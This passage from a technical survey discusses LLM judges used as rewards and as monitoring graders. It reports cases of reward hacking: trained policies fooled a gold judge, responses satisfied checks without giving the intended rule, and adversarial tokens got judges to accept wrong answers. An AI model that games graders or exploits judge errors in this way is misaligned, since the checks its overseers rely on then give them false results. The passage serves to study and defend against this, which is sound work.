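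More recent work on judge models hasn't solved the problem of shared errors. Gupta and Joshi found a method of combining correlated judges that usually beat a majority vote. In another study, combining the judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study used the combined verdict as a reward in training, so the evidence for using a panel of judges as a reward function still comes mostly from scoring fixed outputs.

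### Keeping one grader out of training

A monitoring grader is useful because the policy has had no reason to learn its particular errors, but this changes once its verdicts become the reward. When Helff and colleagues trained a second model directly on the renamed tasks, the gap stayed near zero. Training this way removed the incentive to list trains by name, but the gap could no longer reveal errors in the new reward. For example, a response could identify each eastbound train by the colour and length of its cars instead of by name. It would pass both checks without giving the general rule the task asks for.

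A grader that isn't used for reward can still make the same errors as the one that is. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against reasoning judges. The policies' outputs also fooled the "gold" judge that the study used as its standard, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. A program, a metamorphic test or a person is therefore a better monitor for a language-model grader than a second language model, when one of them can do the job.

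A team can make a monitoring grader less useful as a check without using it as the reward. If the team saves 20 versions of the policy and keeps the one the monitoring grader scores highest, it favours versions that benefit from that grader's mistakes. Repairing the reward grader until the gap disappears has a similar effect, since the repairs cover only errors that the monitoring grader detects. In one study in the survey, researchers retrained a judge on tokens that had made it accept wrong answers. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen, but a new search found other tokens that made the repaired judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

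The monitoring grader is still worth using for these decisions, since the purpose of the comparison is to find and repair errors. But the final accuracy figure should come from a source that wasn't used in those decisions, such as a third grader built by a different method or a few hundred responses marked by hand.
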